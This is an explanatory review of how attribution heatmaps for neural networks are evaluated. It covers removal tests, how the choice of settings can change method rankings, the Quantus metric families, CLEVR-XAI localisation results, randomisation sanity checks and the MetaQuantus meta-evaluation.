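The final comparison used simple inpainting and 25 regions per image. Shapley values scored between 0.40 and 0.47, LRP 0.35, sensitivity analysis 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. LRP beat sensitivity analysis, as it had in 2017, but this time on a much deeper network and with a different removal method.

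This comparison also includes a method that removes one region at a time, which was missing in 2017. That method, PredDiff, scored 0.33, slightly less than LRP, even though it filled the gaps with the same inpainting as the test and Blücher and his co-authors had worked on it themselves. LRP needs only a single backward pass, so it also takes far less computation than PredDiff or Shapley values.

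Using the same removal method for the explanation and the test helps. Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the test's own inpainting and 0.40 with the average colour. This supports Ju and colleagues' complaint that a removal test partly measures how closely an attribution method resembles the test. However, Shapley values still beat LRP with the mismatched colour, so the 0.07 gained from matching doesn't fully explain their lead.

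### Consistency is not correctness

SRG resolves most of the disagreement between versions of one test, although Blücher and colleagues write that it "resolves the disagreement problem". Agreement does not show that the ranking is right. For example, ranking heatmaps by file size would give the same order under all 40 versions, because file size does not depend on the removal method.

Some of the new consistency follows from the formula. SRG cancels any effect that raises or lowers both curves equally, including the effect of a harsh removal method on the random baseline. It does not cancel artefacts that depend on which regions a heatmap selects, such as the different effects of compact and scattered holes. All 40 versions remove regions cumulatively, so they have the same difficulty with regions that interact, such as the two wheels of a bicycle.

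A high R-OMS is open to a similar doubt. Given most of a bicycle, a diffusion model may paint the missing wheel back in. The image then looks natural and the network's score stays high, but the test has not removed the evidence. R-OMS cannot distinguish this from a case where the wheel is gone and the network recognises the bicycle by its frame.

### Choosing the settings that make a method win

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat the freedom to choose settings as a security problem. They ask how much someone could change the outcome of a removal test using only settings that other researchers would accept. Hedström, a Quantus author, was also affiliated with HHI.

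Their score is the area under the curve when pixels are removed most relevant first, so lower is better. On MNIST digits, they compared LRP, sensitivity analysis and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Replacing uniform noise with blur was enough to move LRP from last place to first:

| Attribution method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 20.23 | 22.96 |
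| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then tested all 18 combinations of three region sizes, three removal methods, and heatmaps with or without rescaling. For each attribution method, they looked for the combination that gave it the greatest advantage over the others. On a set of chest X-rays, each of the three attribution methods ranked first under at least one combination.

On ImageNet the search was less successful. Sensitivity analysis came first with the standard settings and in all three attempts at manipulation, although the attempt in favour of KernelSHAP cut its lead to less than half a point (74.21 against 74.66). Sensitivity analysis therefore beat LRP on ImageNet, whereas Blücher and colleagues found the opposite. The studies differ in the network, the LRP software, the removal methods and the score, and nobody has tested which of these explains the disagreement. Wickstrøm and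 colleagues removed pixels only in most-relevant-first order and reported no random baseline, so their scores do not show how much better than a random heatmap a good one could do.

To remedy this, they run all the accepted settings, rank the attribution methods in each, and average the ranks, so that one lucky choice of setting no longer decides the result. LRP came first on average over all four datasets, closely followed by KernelSHAP, and sensitivity analysis came last. LRP also had the best average rank on ImageNet, so sensitivity analysis must have done worse in settings that the paper does not report individually.

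Averaging ranks also has weaknesses, several of which Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. It multiplies the computing time, and the ranks depend on which other methods are compared. Researchers still have to choose which settings are acceptable, and a biased choice would bias the average. Averaging also gives every setting the same weight. Blücher and colleagues found that with a low R-OMS, random removal could beat established attribution methods in both orders, and such a setting arguably should be left out of the average. SRG handles bad settings better, at least when the random baseline is the cause, but averaged ranks also cover choices such as rescaling.

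### Removal tests in 2026

Researchers still use removal tests to compare attribution methods, and some now guard against choosing a convenient setting. Before the final test, *MambaLIFT* settled on replacing pixels with the average colour as its main removal method. It tuned the attribution methods on 1,000 images and compared them on another 1,000, scoring each heatmap by the area between the two curves. It then repeated the comparison with blur.

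In the main result, which used the average colour, the new method looked clearly better, scoring 4.16 on the smaller of two networks against 3.88 for its rival MambaLRP. When the test was repeated with blur, the estimated lead shrank to between 0.003 and 0.118. By criteria set in advance, the new method was then only "non-inferior" on the smaller network and "equivalent" on the larger one. The tuning had also used the average colour, which may have favoured whichever method adapted best to that test.

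The same objection applies to language models, because a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the training text. One response is to delete words at random, with probabilities based on the heatmap's scores, instead of always deleting the top-ranked words. But if a word's score is its probability of being kept, an attribution method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the sentence and can look better for that reason alone, as Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

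They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 average 0.41. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.6, so the test uses the square roots if the target is 60%. The words' ranking by score stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for a range of targets.

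Huang and Chan compared attribution methods, including a new one of their own, on Llama and Mistral models. Their method did well when the test removed the words it had scored highly. When the test kept those words and removed the others, no method was consistently best.

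## What does Quantus measure, and how are its metrics tested?

Quantus is a Python library of metrics for heatmaps and similar explanations of other kinds of data. Some of its metrics are removal tests such as pixel-flipping. Others check, for example, whether a heatmap stays stable when the image changes slightly, or whether it marks the right object. Four of the library's authors and two colleagues later built MetaQuantus, a tool for testing the metrics themselves.

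### Inputs, outputs and six families

Users give Quantus a trained model, a batch of inputs, and a label and a heatmap for each input. In the example from the 2023 Quantus paper by Hedström and colleagues, the user creates a pixel-flipping metric with `quantus.PixelFlipping(perturb_baseline="black", abs=True)` and applies it to the model and data. The library returns the network's scores as it removes more pixels, and can plot them as a curve.

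The first setting turns removed pixels black. The second makes the library ignore the signs of the pixel scores, so strong evidence against the class ranks as high as strong evidence for it. LRP would normally rank such evidence last, so copying this example may remove one of LRP's advantages. Hedström and colleagues caution that results can depend heavily on such choices and built warnings into the library.

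In 2023 Quantus had 27 metrics, compared with two each in the libraries Captum and AIX360 and one in TorchRay. Evaluation was not the main purpose of those three. The project page for Quantus version 0.6.0, the release on offer in October 2026, advertises "35+" metrics and lists 37:

| Family | What its metrics check | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the features with high scores affect the output most? | 9 | 12 |
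| Robustness | Does the heatmap stay stable under small changes to the input? | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | Do the high scores fall inside a marked region? | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Does the heatmap concentrate on a few features? | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | Does the heatmap change when the model or the class does? | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | Does the heatmap satisfy certain mathematical rules? | 3 | 3 |

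The same page warns that the metrics' inventors have not checked these implementations and that a metric may not measure what its inventor claims.

### Faithfulness correlation

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the pixel scores, whereas faithfulness correlation also uses their sizes. It picks a random set of pixels, S, replaces them with a baseline value b such as black, and records how far the network's score drops. It then restores the image and tries another set. The result is the correlation, across all the sets, between that drop and the sum of the heatmap's scores in the set:

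$$\mathrm{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} h_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to b})\right)$$

Suppose that removing three regions one at a time lowers the network's score by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Heatmap scores of 3, 2 and 1 for those regions have a correlation of 1 with these drops. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 give the same AOPC but a correlation of about 0.87, which is still high given how much they exaggerate the first region. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the correlation, so the metric cannot be used to check whether the scores add up to the network's output.

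### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity looks for the largest change in the heatmap when the image changes by no more than a small radius r:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert h(x+\delta) - h(x) \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

The library cannot try every possible change δ, so it tests a random sample, for instance ten, and reports the worst case among them. It has to compute a new heatmap for each altered image, so the user must supply the attribution method as well as the finished heatmaps.

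For example, an input with Euclidean length 10 might have the heatmap (6, 2). Three slightly altered copies produce the heatmaps (6, 3), (3, 6) and (6, 2), which differ from the original by 1, 5 and 0. Max-sensitivity is the largest difference divided by the input's length, so here it is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. Lower scores are better.

A method that returns the same heatmap for every image gets a perfect max-sensitivity score of 0, although it explains nothing. A faithful heatmap can also score badly. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two inputs, 5.00 and 4.99, raising the second by 0.02 moves the output only from 5.00 to 5.01, but the output now comes from the second input. A faithful heatmap should then move all its relevance from the first input to the second, which worsens its max-sensitivity score. Robustness scores are therefore useful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

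### Localisation and the 2015 warning

Localisation metrics compare the heatmap with a mask, a region that someone has marked as relevant. The pointing game gives a heatmap 1 if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance inside the mask M, calculated from non-negative scores:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} h_p}{\sum_{p} h_p}$$

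If 6 of a heatmap's 8 units of relevance fall inside the mask, the result is 0.75. The same heatmap would score 0 in the pointing game if its brightest pixel lay outside the mask.

In 2015, Bach and colleagues refused to judge heatmaps by object masks because their network also used the empty space around a digit. Researchers at HHI nevertheless later proposed two of the mask-based metrics in Quantus, including relevance mass accuracy. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) accept the objection for ordinary photographs. They cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. They therefore build images in which the background carries no information.

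### Questions with a known relevant object

CLEVR-XAI consists of 10,000 computer-generated images, each showing three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that generates the scene records which object the question is about and its pixels, so it can produce the mask automatically. Objects often stand close together or partly hide one another, which makes it harder for the network to rely on the empty space around them.

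There are 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or locating objects. For complex questions, several objects may be relevant, so Arras and colleagues made several masks, from strict to generous. Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For the correct answers, the average relevance mass accuracy was:

| Attribution method | Share on the target object | Share on any object |
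|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients placed almost all its relevance on objects, but put more of it on the wrong objects than LRP did. When the target covered more than 1,000 pixels, the scores rose to 0.82 for sensitivity analysis and 0.91 for LRP. On complex questions with the strictest mask, LRP scored 0.82, integrated gradients 0.67 and Grad-CAM 0.15.

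These figures show each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark and reported the variant that did best. Integrated gradients would have scored only 0.27 with a black image as its starting point. LRP "performed very poorly" when they applied the formula with ε to every layer. Someone without a benchmark would not know which variant to choose.

The masks also assume that the network looks at the objects themselves and not at their shadows, which could help identify a shape. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and LRP's score hardly changed, at 0.87. This is good support for the assumption, though a network may still need to inspect the other objects to rule them out. CLEVR-XAI comes much closer to a known right answer than outlines on photographs do, and the 2015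 objection still applies to those outlines.

### Complexity, axioms and randomised networks

Heatmaps do better on complexity metrics when they concentrate their relevance on few pixels. Sparseness measures this with the Gini index, a measure of inequality, and another metric uses entropy, which is highest when every pixel has the same relevance score. Axiomatic metrics check whether explanations follow fixed rules. One such rule, completeness, requires the relevance scores to add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a baseline. Completeness is closely related to LRP's conservation rule, and meaningless scores can also satisfy it.

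Randomisation metrics have caused more dispute. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap hardly changes, it presumably does not depend on what the network has learned. They suggested discarding methods that fail this test. Guided backpropagation, a relative of deconvolution, failed, while sensitivity analysis and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues found the opposite order on CLEVR-XAI, where guided backpropagation ranked above the other two.

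Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a similar conflict with removal tests. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat sensitivity analysis and integrated gradients on this test, but did worse on the randomisation test.

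One of their two explanations is that the test rewards noise. It measures the similarity of two heatmaps partly by whether their pixel values rise and fall together, which the values in two unrelated patterns of noise almost never do. An attribution method that produced fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Derivatives in deep networks resemble noise, which raises the score of sensitivity analysis.

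The other explanation is that a partly randomised network still has much in common with the original, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the network respond to it. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. In one network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after the researchers randomised a layer were still strongly correlated.

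The inventors of LRP had an interest in this conclusion, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that removal tests are not neutral either. But the problem with noise follows from the similarity formula, so it doesn't depend on the inventors' interest or on removal tests. Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check of whether randomising the network affects the heatmap at all, but reject it as a way to rank methods that pass. Quantus now includes two revised versions of the test. One averages heatmaps over several noisy copies before comparing them, and the other checks whether the heatmap becomes more complex after full randomisation.

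### Testing the metrics with MetaQuantus

Metrics from the same family can also rank attribution methods differently. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which sensitivity analysis comes first or last among three methods, depending on the faithfulness metric.

Nobody can check a metric's validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to, without correct heatmaps to compare with. Hedström and colleagues argue that this problem also applies to artificial data such as CLEVR-XAI, because its masks may not match what the network used. They test reliability instead, which requires only changes whose effect on the network's prediction they can observe.

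MetaQuantus adds noise either to the image or to the network's weights. Minor noise leaves the predicted class unchanged, and a good metric should then give similar scores and rank the attribution methods in the same order. Disruptive noise changes the predicted class, and the metric's scores should then differ clearly and be worse than before. Each of the four checks produces a number from 0 to 1, and their average is the meta-consistency score.

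The table shows the ImageNet results for noise in the weights. The last column is a deliberately useless metric that returns the same scores whatever happens, which Hedström and colleagues built to check their own method:

| Check | Pixel-flipping | Faithfulness correlation | Useless metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores after minor noise | 0.515 | 0.497 | 1 |
| Different scores after disruptive noise | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0 |
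| Same ranking after minor noise | 0.719 | 0.329 | 1 |
| Worse scores after disruptive noise | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.490 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 is therefore not a good result, and faithfulness correlation scored below that. Its ranking score of 0.329 is especially poor, because it is about what random ranking would produce. The experiment compared three attribution methods, so a metric that ranked them at random would put a method in the same place a third of the time.

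The first row is the average p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the scores before and after the noise. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A metric with some randomness of its own can therefore get about 0.5 even if it is perfectly resilient, while one whose scores never change gets 1.

Pixel-flipping scored 0.698 on ImageNet, max-sensitivity 0.610, relevance mass accuracy 0.580, the pointing game 0.537 and faithfulness correlation 0.480. These scores are averaged over noise in the images and in the weights. Across four image collections, the robustness and randomisation families did best and complexity worst. The pointing game reacted weakly to disruption, probably because a large mask is easy to hit by accident. It reacted more strongly on a collection where the mask covered only a quarter of the image.

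### Reliable but possibly wrong

Hedström and colleagues state in the MetaQuantus paper that a reliable metric need not be valid, and their results include a good example. The parameter-randomisation test scored 0.697 on ImageNet, almost the same as pixel-flipping. Yet two of the co-authors, Samek and Lapuschkin, had also co-written the paper that rejects this test as a way of ranking attribution methods.

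A metric could even get a high meta-consistency score without using the heatmap it is supposed to evaluate. For example, it might report only the network's confidence in its original answer. Minor noise would hardly change that number, and disruptive noise would lower it. All attribution methods would tie, so their ranking would never change. MetaQuantus can therefore identify an erratic metric, but a good result does not show that a "faithfulness" metric measures faithfulness.

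### Metrics on satellite images

In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) used MetaQuantus to test ten metrics from five families on satellite and aerial images. The metrics came from work on ordinary photographs, where a class usually means an object with a few distinctive parts. In an aerial image, farmland or forest can fill most of the frame, and any part of it looks much like the rest.

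This redundancy weakens removal tests. In one image, blacking out a patch of farmland raised the network's confidence score for farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. In another, the score was still 0.98 after the researchers removed the top-ranked 10% of pixels, and 0.64 after they removed half. A faithful heatmap can therefore appear worse for a class that covers a large area than for one that covers a small area. Klotz and colleagues recommend removing the least relevant pixels first to reduce this bias.

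Localisation metrics fail when a single class, such as forest, fills the whole image, because the mask then covers every pixel and any heatmap gets a perfect score. Robustness and randomisation metrics were more stable, in line with the earlier MetaQuantus results, although both studies used the same tool, which gives stable metrics higher scores.

Complexity metrics also favour compact heatmaps even when the class is spread across the image. For a picture of a forest, a heatmap that covered almost all the trees scored 0.08 for sparseness, while an LRP heatmap concentrated on a small area scored 0.47, which counts as better. Klotz and colleagues call the compact heatmap misleading. That judgement assumes the network used the whole forest, but it might have recognised the forest from one small patch.
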